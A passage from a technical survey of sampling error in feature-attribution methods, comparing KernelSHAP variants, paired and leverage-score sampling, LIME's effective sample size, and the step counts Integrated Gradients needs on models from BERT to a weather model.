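$$\beta^* = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf 1\, \frac{\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1} b - v(\mathbf 1) + v(\mathbf 0)}{\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)$$

The matrix $A$ contains the probability that each pair of features appears together. It depends only on the number of features, while $b$ depends on the model. The fraction adjusts the scores so that they add up to the required total.

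The original KernelSHAP draws $n$ coalitions and replaces $A$ and $b$ with the sample averages $\hat A$ and $\hat b$. Covert and Lee's unbiased version computes $A$ exactly from a formula and estimates only $b$.

Both versions are consistent: they converge to the exact Shapley values as $n$ grows, because the sample averages approach $A$ and $b$ by the law of large numbers and the solution varies continuously with both. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible runs equals the exact value at every finite $n$. Covert and Lee's version is unbiased because its result is linear in the estimate of $b$. The original multiplies $\hat b$ by the inverse of $\hat A$, and the average of an inverse generally differs from the inverse of the average. For example, a number that is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability has a mean of 0.5, but its reciprocal has a mean of 2.08 instead of 2. The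 errors in $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are also correlated, because both estimates come from the same coalitions. Covert and Lee could therefore prove that the original is consistent but not that it is unbiased.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, concluded on a technicality that the estimator is not unbiased. There is always some chance that the sampled coalitions are too alike to determine a unique solution (all $n$ draws could be the same coalition), and an estimator without a unique value cannot be unbiased. This argument does not establish how large the bias is when the solution is unique.

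The unbiased version can be less accurate than the original regression when features don't interact. Consider a model with two features that outputs 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 2 with both, so each Shapley value is 1. Suppose that six of ten draws are the coalition {1} and four are {2}. The original regression returns exactly 1 and 1, because a linear model fits these outputs perfectly however often each coalition occurs. The unbiased version is calculated as if each coalition came up half the time, and returns 1.2 and 0.8. In general, the original's variance depends on how far the model is from additive, whereas the unbiased version also has noise from the additive part.

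Covert and Lee split the mean squared error into variance and squared bias, using 250 runs on one prediction from a census income dataset. Variance made up most of the error for both versions. The original version had almost no bias and much lower variance than the other, so they recommend it in practice. They found similar results on more examples and two other datasets.

They also observed, but could not prove, that the original's variance fell in proportion to $1/n$. Mayer and Wüthrich proved this for large $n$ and derived the constant, which a user can estimate from the sampled coalitions. In their test, the formula matched the spread of 1,000 repeated runs at 256 or more samples. With four features, the test had only 14 coalitions to sample, so it is weak evidence for problems in which the sample covers a tiny share of the coalitions.

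### Paired sampling

Covert and Lee also proposed evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, which contains all the other features. A simple example is a product of two features, $v(z) = z_1 z_2$. In a random ordering, feature 1 gets a contribution of 0 if it arrives before feature 2 and 1 if it arrives after. Reversing the ordering swaps these two values, so the average over an ordering and its reverse is exactly ½, which is feature 1's Shapley value.

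Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one ordering and its reverse give exact Shapley values for every model whose interactions involve at most two features. For the same models with $d$ features, paired KernelSHAP needs $d-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements to be exact, which is 18 coalitions in total for ten features.

With more complex interactions, pairing helps only under certain conditions, because each pair takes two evaluations. For the unbiased version, Covert and Lee prove that $n$ pairs are at least as precise as $2n$ single coalitions if the matrix

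$$G_v = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(Z v(Z),\, (\mathbf 1 - Z)\, v(\mathbf 1 - Z)\bigr)$$

is positive semi-definite. Roughly, this means that the two halves of a pair tend to err in opposite directions. They show that the diagonal of $G_v$ is never negative and conclude that pairing lowers the variance of every Shapley estimate. That conclusion is too strong, since each estimate combines all the components of $b$. Consider an additive model whose output is −2 with no features and +2 with all of them. Each complement then has exactly the opposite output, both halves of a pair contribute the same amount to the estimate, and the second evaluation adds nothing.

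For the original version, whether pairing lowers the variance depends on the residual, the difference between $v(S)$ and the best additive fit. One part of the residual is equal for a coalition and its complement, and the other changes sign between them. Pairing cancels the equal part and leaves the sign-changing part unchanged. For large samples and the same number of evaluations, pairing lowers the variance if the equal part is larger than the sign-changing part, and in the worst case it doubles the variance. Mayer and Wüthrich's theorem that pairing never hurts is based on comparing $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, which gives the paired version twice as many evaluations.

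The gains have been large in practice. Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions on each of four datasets and compared how many samples each estimator needed to reach the same mean squared error. The table shows these numbers relative to the original estimator with pairing.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
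| Unbiased, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Original | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| Original, paired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On average, pairing cut the number of samples the original needed about ninefold. By the square-root law, this is equivalent to cutting the error to a third at a fixed sample count. The smallest gain, a factor of 2.5, was on the breast cancer data, where the model was a logistic regression. In separate tests, *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) found that pairing cut the squared error of the paper's own estimator by a factor of about four or more at every sample size.

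Paired orderings and paired KernelSHAP are harder to rank. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found regression much more accurate than plain random orderings on two decision trees. In a ten-feature example, Mayer and Wüthrich found that a pair of orderings gave lower variance than a pair of coalitions. But they counted 20 evaluations for the orderings and two for the coalitions, and KernelSHAP had lower variance after adjusting for this. When a model is a sum of parts that share no features, even a single ordering gives the correct total for each part, which KernelSHAP does not guarantee.

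### When the budget approaches the number of coalitions

The square-root law assumes independent draws, which waste samples when there are few features. Ten features have only 1,022 coalitions apart from the empty and full ones. Evaluating each once gives exact Shapley values, whereas 1,022 independent draws repeat some coalitions and miss others. Musco and Witter explain that the SHAP library, the standard implementation of KernelSHAP, therefore evaluates all coalitions of a given size when the budget allows. In their own method, sampling without replacement made little difference with many features, but with few features it cut the error by a factor of 1.1 to 10, and by more as the budget neared the total number of coalitions.

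Error estimates must account for sampling without replacement. When $n$ of $N$ coalitions are drawn this way with equal probability, the variance of their average is about $1 - n/N$ times what it would be with replacement, and it reaches 0 when all the coalitions have been sampled. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, points out that the variance estimate from an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the coalitions as if they were independent, may not reach 0 at that point. Aanes instead adapts variance estimates designed for finite populations.

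### Estimators with guarantees at finite sample counts

The results so far hold for large $n$ but don't specify how large. Leverage SHAP has a bound for finite samples. It solves the same regression as KernelSHAP but draws coalitions according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the fit. Musco and Witter prove that a coalition of size $k$ has a leverage score of $1/\binom{d}{k}$, so every size has the same total probability, and the method picks a size uniformly and then a random coalition of that size. With ten features, 22% of its draws have size one or nine, compared with 39% for KernelSHAP. The method reweights the sampled coalitions to keep the target the same.

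The number of evaluations in the bound is of order

$$d \log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}$$

With probability $1-\delta$, the estimate $\tilde\phi$ then satisfies $\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\gamma\|\phi\|^2$. Because $\epsilon$ bounds a squared error, the second term again gives the square-root law. The factor $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive model fits $v$. It is 0 when $v$ is additive and grows with interactions, and the user cannot compute it without evaluating every coalition. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the required sample count grows but not its value. The proof also does not strictly cover the released code, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random.

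On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, a gain equivalent to doubling the samples. With ten evaluations per feature on a dataset about communities, Leverage SHAP's median error was 10% of the length of the vector of scores, compared with 13% for the library version and 30% for a KernelSHAP that used neither paired samples nor sampling without replacement.

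Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, later proved finite-sample bounds for the original KernelSHAP too. *Adalina* (2026) gives explicit constants for the unbiased version. If the output never exceeds $C$ in absolute value, then

$$n = \frac{8C^2\, d \log d}{\epsilon^2}\, \log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

evaluations keep the total error $\|\hat\phi - \phi\|$ below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $C = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 68,000 evaluations for ten features, although evaluating every coalition would take only 1,024. For thirty features it is about 300,000, far below the billion or so coalitions. The bound has to cover the worst possible model with outputs in that range, so it is a poor guide to what a typical model needs.

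*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) analyses when the large-sample formulas become reliable. It splits the error into a leading term, whose square falls as $1/n$, and a remainder that falls faster. If the outputs are bounded and the leading squared error grows in proportion to $d$, the remainder becomes negligible at sample counts of order $d \log^4 d$ for KernelSHAP and $d \log^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP. These counts are sufficient but may not be necessary, and their constants are unspecified, so they do not prove that KernelSHAP needs more samples than Leverage SHAP.

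Better sampling mainly reduces the constant $s$ in the square-root law, and approximating the model itself can reduce it much further. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses a tree-based approximation of $v$ to remove noise from a sampling estimate. With enough samples, the resulting estimate's error was sometimes several orders of magnitude lower than Leverage SHAP's, but only where trees approximated $v$ well.

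Some convergence theorems do not bound the sampling error. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) updates the scores in small batches and carries over part of the previous estimate each time. Its theorems take the number of coalitions per batch to infinity and treat KernelSHAP's estimate as the truth. They therefore describe how quickly the updates settle, not how far the result lies from the exact Shapley values. The reported reduction of up to 85% in running time is for explanations of a whole dataset. For single predictions on a bike-sharing dataset, the reduction was about a third.

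### LIME and the effective sample size

LIME weights its samples unequally, so the nominal count $N$ can greatly overstate how much information they contain. For a weighted average of independent values with standard deviation $s$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j Y_j}{\sum_j w_j}\right) = s^2\, \frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\bigl(\sum_j w_j\bigr)^2} = \frac{s^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j w_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

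The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $N$ when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single sample dominates. LIME computes its coefficients from such weighted averages, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is a reasonable guide to their precision too.

The weights depend on the distance measure as much as on the kernel width. If an image has 20 superpixels and LIME hides each with probability ½, a typical sample hides ten. The squared Euclidean distance between the sample's list of ones and zeros and the original's list of ones is 10. The cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, is $1 - \sqrt{10/20} = 0.293$, and its square is only 0.086. The table shows how the choice of distance affects the weight $\exp(-D^2/\nu^2)$ and a run with 1,000 samples.

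| Kernel width $\nu$ | Weight of a typical sample, Euclidean | Effective samples, Euclidean | Weight of a typical sample, cosine | Effective samples, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 10⁻⁷⁰ | a handful | 0.25 | about 720 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | a handful | 0.71 | about 970 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | a few dozen | 0.92 | nearly 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.67 | about 990 | 1.00 | nearly 1,000 |

With the Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 0.25, hiding one more superpixel divides a sample's weight by about nine million. Only the samples that hide the fewest superpixels then have much influence, and there are too few of them to determine 20 coefficients. With the cosine distance and the same width, most of the samples still have influence. A kernel width can therefore be interpreted only if the distance is also stated.

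The analysis in *GLIME* uses the Euclidean distance, which its experiments set explicitly, and its account of LIME's instability applies to that case. For $d$ superpixels, an error of $\epsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, it derives sample counts that are sufficient up to a constant:

$$\text{LIME: } \frac{d^9\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{4d}{\delta}, \qquad \text{GLIME-Binomial: } \frac{d^5\, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{4d}{\delta}$$

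GLIME-Binomial, the close-sampling variant described earlier, weights all its samples equally, so its effective sample size is $N$. *GLIME* bases its claim of exponentially faster convergence on the ratio of the two sufficient sample counts, but both are far larger than necessary. At a width of 0.25, the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$ alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, yet *GLIME* reports stable results from GLIME-Binomial with 200 to 400 samples.

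In its experiments on 100 ImageNet images, removing the weights at narrow widths made LIME clearly more stable, while removing the penalty term helped only a little. This suggests that the shortage of effective samples contributes more to the instability than the penalty does.

GLIME-Binomial can be stable at narrow widths without its scores being accurate. Its sampling formula hides each superpixel with probability $1/(1 + e^{1/\nu^2})$, which is about one in nine million at a width of 0.25. Taken literally, this means a run of 1,024 samples would nearly always consist of unaltered copies of the image, which contain no information about any superpixel. *GLIME* reports that different seeds still agreed almost perfectly on the top 20 superpixels at these settings, with a score of 0.998 out of 1.

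Random sampling is also unnecessary at such a small width. As the width shrinks, each superpixel's coefficient in LIME's fit without the penalty approaches the drop in output from hiding that superpixel alone, up to a constant shared by all superpixels. With 20 superpixels, computing those drops exactly takes 21 evaluations, one on the full image and one with each superpixel hidden.

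## Experiments that raise the number of steps

The error formulas for IG describe how fast the scores converge once the points are close enough together, but not how many points a trained network needs. To find that number, researchers run IG on the same inputs at several step counts. For most networks nobody can compute the exact scores, so they either compare the sum of each run's scores with the known change in output, which gives the completeness gap, or compare the scores with those from a reference run that used many more steps.

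Errors that cancel don't show up in the gap. Researchers also usually report the gap relative to the change in output, so it can be large simply because the input and the baseline have nearly the same output.

A reference run allows a comparison feature by feature. However, it has an error of its own. If the error shrinks as $c/m$, a run with $n$ steps differs from a reference with $M$ steps by

$$\frac{c}{n} - \frac{c}{M} = \frac{c}{n}\left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right).$$

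The difference from a 512-step reference is 88% of the true error for a 64-step run but only 50% for a 256-step run, so the 256-step run looks twice as accurate as it is. Comparing $n$ steps with $2n$ also measures only half of the error.

The summary statistic can hide errors too. Scores that are all 20% too small still have a correlation of 1 with the correct scores, and the overlap between two sets of top $k$ features depends only on which features are in them. An average over many inputs can hide a few very large errors. On a dataset with 6,941 features, Michiels and colleagues found a median gap of 0.003 for plain IG, but the largest gap among 25,450 explanations was about 200,000 times the smallest.

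### Language models

Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured the relative gap on BERT and RoBERTa language models trained to classify text in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*. They tested the base and large versions of both models on two collections of news articles (AG News and 20 News) and one of sentences with positive or negative sentiment (SST-2). They drew 100 test texts for each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Their baseline was the vector for which the model's output was closest to uniform across the classes.

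They defined a text's ideal step count as the first one at which the gap is within 5%, the tolerance that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. For BERT-large on AG News, more than 60 of the 100 texts met this tolerance within 100 steps, and 98 met it within 1,000. A fixed count of 1,000 would therefore use at least ten times the necessary computation on more than half of the texts and still be too small for two. Across all twelve combinations, 1,186 of the 1,200 texts met the tolerance within 1,000 steps. None of the other 14 involved BERT-base, and five were SST-2 sentences with RoBERTa-base.

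More steps did not reliably help the difficult texts. Some still had gaps above 100% with more than 1,000 steps, and some gaps exceeded 700% at 5,000 steps. For individual texts, the gap rose and fell as the number of steps increased. Makino and colleagues plotted the gradient along the path for one text whose error was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870. The gradient was close to 0 except at a narrow peak, which the 870-step run sampled and the 270-step run missed.

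Missing the peak completely would give a gap of about 100%. Larger gaps probably come from a point that lands on a narrow peak and gets too much weight, or from a small change in output. Makino and colleagues suspect the cause is oscillating gradients that should cancel over the whole path. In the texts they inspected, the errors were concentrated in a few words, so a reader of the heatmap would see a strong contribution that does not exist.

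They therefore argue for setting the count separately for each text. The steep part of the path differs in position and width between texts, so a count that suits one can be too small or needlessly large for another. They recommend starting with a power of two and doubling it until the gap settles. They worry that the repeated runs would add up to too much computation, but with the right-hand rule, a program can reuse the earlier runs. Every point of an $m$-step run is also a point of the $2m$-step run, so a program that keeps the sum of its gradients only has to compute the gradients at the $m$ new points.

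The ideal step counts probably underestimate how many steps a text needs. Because the gap fluctuates, its first drop below 5% can be a coincidence, and it may exceed 5% again a few steps later. Sotoudeh and Thakur had guarded against this by also checking slightly larger step counts.

Makino and colleagues also tried Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which gave consistently larger gaps than the plain Riemann sum. Narrow peaks delay the fast convergence expected from the smooth activation functions in BERT and RoBERTa.

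### InceptionV3 and the placement of points

Swain and Singhi tested their optimised point positions on about 40,000 ImageNet images that the classifier InceptionV3 labels correctly. The table shows the average relative gap for IG and two of its variants, with equally spaced points and with optimised ones.

| Method | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
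| IG, optimised | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur IG | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| Blur IG, optimised | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG, optimised | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

For plain IG, the first doubling of the number of points cuts the gap by 47% and the last cuts it by 60%. The average gap is still above the 5% tolerance at 128 points. Optimised placement helps most at 16 points, where it lowers the gap to 0.404, but plain IG with 32 equally spaced points has a slightly smaller gap. At 128 points, optimised placement lowers the gap by only 0.001.

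Swain and Singhi claim that optimising the points reduces the number needed by up to a factor of four. The table supports this for Blur IG, which has the same gap with 16 optimised points as with 64 equally spaced ones, but for IG the reduction is less than twofold. They also write that Guided IG performs as well with 16 optimised points as with 128 equally spaced ones, although the gap is 0.666 with the former and 0.612 with the latter.

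Guided IG barely improves with more steps because its path depends on the step count. At each step it moves only the features with small gradients, so a run with more steps takes a different path instead of sampling the old one more finely. It leaves the features with large gradients until late, and Swain and Singhi found that the gradient's rate of change spikes at the end of the path.

The gap of 0.612 is still a numerical error, because completeness holds along any path. In principle, a user could shrink the gap by saving the path from one run and integrating along it with more points, but the scores would still depend on the number of steps used to construct the path.

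Swain and Singhi use the same positions for every image. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, instead place the points separately for each image, also on InceptionV3. Their method has two stages:

1. Divide the path into a few equal intervals and compute the class probability at each boundary. This needs only forward passes.
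2. Share the steps among the intervals in proportion to the square root of the change in probability, then run ordinary IG within each interval.

In Bhat and Raychowdhury's example image, the probability reaches 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and ends at 0.89. Suppose the path is split into four intervals, and the probability changes by 0.83, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 across them. The square-root rule would divide 100 steps into about 69, 15, 8 and 8. Dividing them in direct proportion to the changes would give about 93, 4, 1 and 1, and they rejected this method because the flat intervals got almost no steps. Using more than eight intervals caused the same problem even with the square root.

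They measured running time as a function of the absolute gap that the user will accept. Compared with equal spacing, the method had these effects:

| Accepted gap | Reduction in steps | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.005 | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |

Tightening the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.005 made equally spaced IG 3.3 times slower, close to the fourfold increase expected if the error is proportional to $1/m$. The two-stage method became 2.3 to 2.5 times slower. Its first stage took 0.2% to 3.2% of the total time.

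These results seem to conflict with Swain and Singhi's, where better placement stopped helping as the number of points grew. One possible reason, which neither experiment tests, is that Swain and Singhi's positions suit the typical image. Once the grid is fine, the remaining error may come from steep places that are specific to each image. Swain and Singhi also estimated the positions from gradients at only 128 points.

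Bhat and Raychowdhury also place their points according to the change in output, the same quantity that the gap is used to check. They did not compare their maps with a reference run, so their speedups apply to the total and may be smaller for individual pixels.

### Comparisons of individual scores

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* compares IG runs of 1 to 256 steps with a 300-step run, using the image classifier AlexNet on the ImageNet validation images. It concludes from the mean absolute difference that 128 steps are sufficient. The reference run uses 300 steps because Sundararajan and colleagues gave that as the upper end of what IG needs.

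If the error shrinks as $1/m$, the comparison measures 57% of the error at 128 steps but only 15% at 256. So the curve would flatten somewhat even if the scores were still changing at 300 steps. The paper assumes convergence at about 128 steps in its other experiments, including those on the deeper networks VGG16 and ResNet-50.

The same paper reports large errors with a single step. With a baseline of zero, one-step IG under the right-hand rule is the input multiplied by its gradient. These scores differed from the many-step IG scores by an average of 79% on AlexNet, 98% on VGG16 and 94% on ResNet-50.

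In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) needed convergence at a much finer level. They split IG scores into the contributions of pathways, which are chains of connected neurons from input to output. A pathway's contribution is the product of the derivatives along its chain, integrated from baseline to input. The contributions of all the pathways that start at one pixel add up to that pixel's IG score.

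One experiment varied the step count on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using 1,012 images of the digit 3 and the 16,384 pathways from one first-layer neuron to the output for "3". It compared runs of 8 to 256 steps with a 512-step reference run. With 64 steps, the change in individual contributions was at least two orders of magnitude smaller than a typical contribution. The sets of the 10, 100 and 1,000 strongest pathways also overlapped with those in the reference run by more than 90% on the vast majority of images.

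With 8 steps, the completeness gap for the whole network was already below 1% of the change in output, but all 16,384 contributions were exactly 0 for 179 of the 1,012 images. With 16 steps, they were all 0 for 38 images. The neuron was presumably active only on a short stretch of the path that fell between two sampled points, so the coarse runs missed it. A user who checked only the gap would have accepted 8 steps. Liu and colleagues left these images out of the overlap figures at 8 and 16 steps, which makes the coarse runs look better than they were.

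ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, needed many more steps. Averaged over 50 images of pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. For convertibles, it was still 1.1% at 512 steps. Errors of opposite sign on different images can cancel in these averages, so the gap for a single image may be larger.

Rankings can also be stable when the gap is large. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explained the language model SmolLM3-3B's uncertainty about its answers to four synthetic medical questions. It used Expected Gradients, a variant of IG that draws baselines and points along the path at random. With a baseline of zero, raising the number of samples barely changed the order of the words (median rank correlation 0.98). But the sum of the scores missed the required total by a median of 0.64, on an uncertainty measure that ranges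 from 0 to 1, and the added samples changed the scores by 34% of the length of the score vector.

Achara and colleagues got much smaller gaps when they used a matching prompt without the decisive test result as the baseline. Random sampling then left a median gap of 0.014, and ordinary IG with a dense grid cut the largest of the four gaps to about 0.00001. In one case they used 128 other prompts as baselines for the same question and had to refine the integral for five of them. So the number of steps needed can depend on the baseline even when the model and input stay the same.

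A weather model similar to Google DeepMind's GraphCast is at the other extreme. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, explained 50 random forecasts and the 50 with the largest errors, using the long-term average weather as the baseline. With four steps, the attributions accounted for a median of 96% of the change in output in the high-error group. The maps and rankings also correlated well before and after each doubling of the step count, starting from four. Lucatelli and colleagues made four steps the default in their software, but they recommend eight for users with a graphics processor because some forecasts still had gaps above 5%.

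With 64 steps, the attributions for two forecasts during Hurricane Laura accounted for 99.99% of the change. The four-step maps looked much the same, and only two of the ten highest-ranked inputs for temperature swapped places. The model copies the previous value of the forecast variable directly to its output, which probably makes much of the path close to linear and so easy to integrate.

### What carries over between models

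Step counts do not carry over. The results below use different measures of accuracy, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

| Model | Steps | Accuracy at that count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 4 | median gap of 4% on high-error forecasts | Lucatelli and colleagues |
| Small digit classifier | 8 | gap below 1%, but some pathways missed entirely | Liu and colleagues |
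| AlexNet | 128 | close to a 300-step run | *Fast Axiomatic Attribution* |
| InceptionV3 | 128 | mean gap of 6.6% | Swain and Singhi |
| ViT-B/16 | 128 | gap of 1.8% for the average of one class | Liu and colleagues |
| BERT-large on AG News | 1,000 | 98 of 100 texts had come within 5% | Makino and colleagues |

These differences may also depend on which output was explained, not only on model size and architecture. The experiments on the weather model and the digit classifier explained outputs without a softmax, whereas those on InceptionV3 and BERT explained class probabilities, which saturate near 0 and 1. None of the experiments varies the output while keeping the model fixed, so it is unclear how much this contributes.

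Large errors had the same cause on InceptionV3 and BERT. The gradient was concentrated in a short part of the path, which coarse grids sampled badly. On InceptionV3, the location of this steep part was similar from image to image, so one set of optimised positions can serve them all. Swain and Singhi attribute this similarity to the model's training on images of varying brightness, and they expect training on blurred images to shift the steep part for Blur IG. On BERT and RoBERTa, the location varied between texts, so shared positions would probably help less. A new model or baseline needs its own positions as well as its own step count.

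No single check was reliable across models either. In the digit classifier, the gap stabilized before the pathway contributions did. In SmolLM3-3B, the ranking was stable long before the scores added up to the expected total.

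## Experiments that repeat runs and raise the number of samples

Methods that sample at random, unlike plain IG, can be tested simply by rerunning them with different seeds. The experimenter keeps the model, the input and all other settings fixed and measures how much the scores, ranks or selected features differ between runs. Repeating this at several sample counts shows how fast the differences shrink. For example, *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) computes 20 KernelSHAP explanations for each of ten inputs per dataset and tracks how their agreement changes with the sample budget.

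The usual measure of agreement between two sets of features is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of five features with four in common have an index of 4/6, or 0.67. If they have three in common, the index is 3/7, or 0.43.

### How feature selection amplifies sampling noise

In *S-LIME* (a different method from the *s-LIME* of Gaudel et al.), Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case, with 1,000 perturbations and five selected features per run. LIME selected only three features consistently, and their order changed between runs.

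They then measured the average Jaccard index between 20 runs for the first feature selected, the first two, and so on. They did the same for 50 tumours and for a recurrent neural network's predictions of sepsis risk in 50 intensive-care patients. The table compares ordinary LIME with S-LIME, which adds perturbations until a statistical test is satisfied or the number of perturbations reaches a cap.

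| Features compared | One tumour, 1,000 samples | One tumour, up to 10,000 | 50 tumours, 1,000 | 50 tumours, up to 10,000 | 50 sepsis cases, 1,000 | 50 sepsis cases, up to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| First two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| First three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| First four | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
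| First five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The five-feature lists for the single tumour agreed less than the average for 50 tumours. Agreement was much worse for the sepsis model, which takes 25 measurements at each of 24 hours, so LIME had to choose among 600 features with only 1,000 samples. Larger samples restored most of the agreement, but the comparison reports only the caps on perturbations, not the number each run used, so it is unclear how much extra computation the improvement took.

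The amount of noise also depends on the model. On the same tumour data, again with 1,000 samples, the index for five features was 0.55 for one neural network prediction and 0.18 for one support-vector machine prediction.

Part of the instability comes from how LIME selects features. In these experiments it used LASSO, a regression that adds features one at a time, at each step adding the one that correlates best with the part of the output not yet explained. If two features have nearly equal correlations, a tiny sampling error can decide which one is added. That feature gets its full coefficient, and if the list is then complete, the other gets a score of 0.

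Zhou, Hooker and Wang show this with the function $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, with independent features and no noise in the output. An ordinary regression on all three features would return exactly 1, 0.75 and 0.7 in every run. But with 1,000 samples, LASSO selected $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs. A user who asked for two features would therefore see a score of about 0.7 for $x_3$ in about a fifth of the runs and 0 in the rest.

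Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 samples would halve it. By a normal approximation, about 5% of runs would then rank the two coefficients in the wrong order. If the coefficients were equal, no number of samples would settle their order.

A second test used a function of five features with known local weights, including two pairs of features with close weights. In all 20 runs, LIME selected the same top feature, the same top three and the same five. The index fell to 0.82 for the top two and 0.79 for the top four, where the cutoff fell between the members of a close pair. These values imply that LIME ranked one member of the first pair higher in 17 runs and the other in three, and ranked each member of the second pair higher in about half the runs. The instability was therefore confined to near-ties, which a user could report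 as ties instead of drawing enough samples to separate them.

### The number of background rows in SHAP

SHAP methods replace unknown features with values from background rows, so the number of rows is a second sample count. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested how this number affects explanations of a small neural network that predicts death in hospital from 21 variables. They drew 100 random background sets at each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000 rows, and explained the same 13,476 admissions with each set. They used DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's method for neural networks. It samples no coalitions, so the choice of rows was the only source of randomness in the scores.

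Increasing the background set from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the scores by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable, with a median of 13. The square-root law predicts a factor of 10. The reported variances imply a typical standard deviation for the platelet count score of about 0.16 with 100 rows and 0.04 with 1,000. The model's output is a probability, so 0.16 is a large error.

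Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by total absolute score over all admissions, split each ranking into quarters, and compared which variables fell in each quarter. The average Jaccard index rose from 0.87 with 100 rows to 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter measure, which checks whether neighbouring variables keep their order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Both measures were lowest in the middle quarters. A user could therefore trust the broad grouping more than the exact order, especially for variables of middling importance.

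Adding up scores over thousands of patients does not remove this error, because all the explanations in a run share the same background rows. But the results come from one dataset and one network, so other models may need more or fewer rows.

As shown in the mathematical analysis, sampling more coalitions cannot correct the error from a background set that is too small. In a linear risk model that adds 0.01 for each year of age, for example, the Shapley value of age is 0.01 times the difference between the patient's age and the average age in the background rows. If the population has a mean age of 65 and a standard deviation of 17 years, the Shapley value for an 80-year-old should be 0.15. The average age in 100 random rows typically differs from the population mean by 1.7 years, which shifts the Shapley value by 0.017.

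Once KernelSHAP has enough coalitions to solve its regression, it recovers a linear model's scores exactly, so all of the error here comes from the rows. A run with 10,000 coalitions and 100 rows takes about a million model evaluations and is typically off by 0.017. A run with 1,000 coalitions and 1,000 rows takes the same number of evaluations and reduces the error to about 0.005.

A seed test therefore has to draw new background rows as well as new coalitions, because this error is the same in every run that uses the same rows.

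### Seeking the same stability with fewer evaluations

Because model evaluations take a lot of compute, some recent methods are designed to choose better samples instead of adding more. *Green LIME* replaces LIME's random perturbations with points chosen using the theory of experimental design. An algorithm searches for the points that would make the fitted coefficients most precise, given the kernel's weights, and this search needs no model evaluations.

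With one feature, the best design has two points, one on each side of the input. Evaluating a deterministic model twice at the same point gives no new information, so the method scatters its remaining samples near these two points. It also includes the original input.

The test used a polynomial of one variable, explained at 11 points. At each point, the experimenters ran ordinary LIME and the designed version 100 times with ten samples per run. They measured the squared error of the fitted line, with more weight near the input. The designed samples lowered the average error at ten of the 11 points, by 0.02% to 21%. At the remaining point, on the edge of the range, they raised it by 35%.

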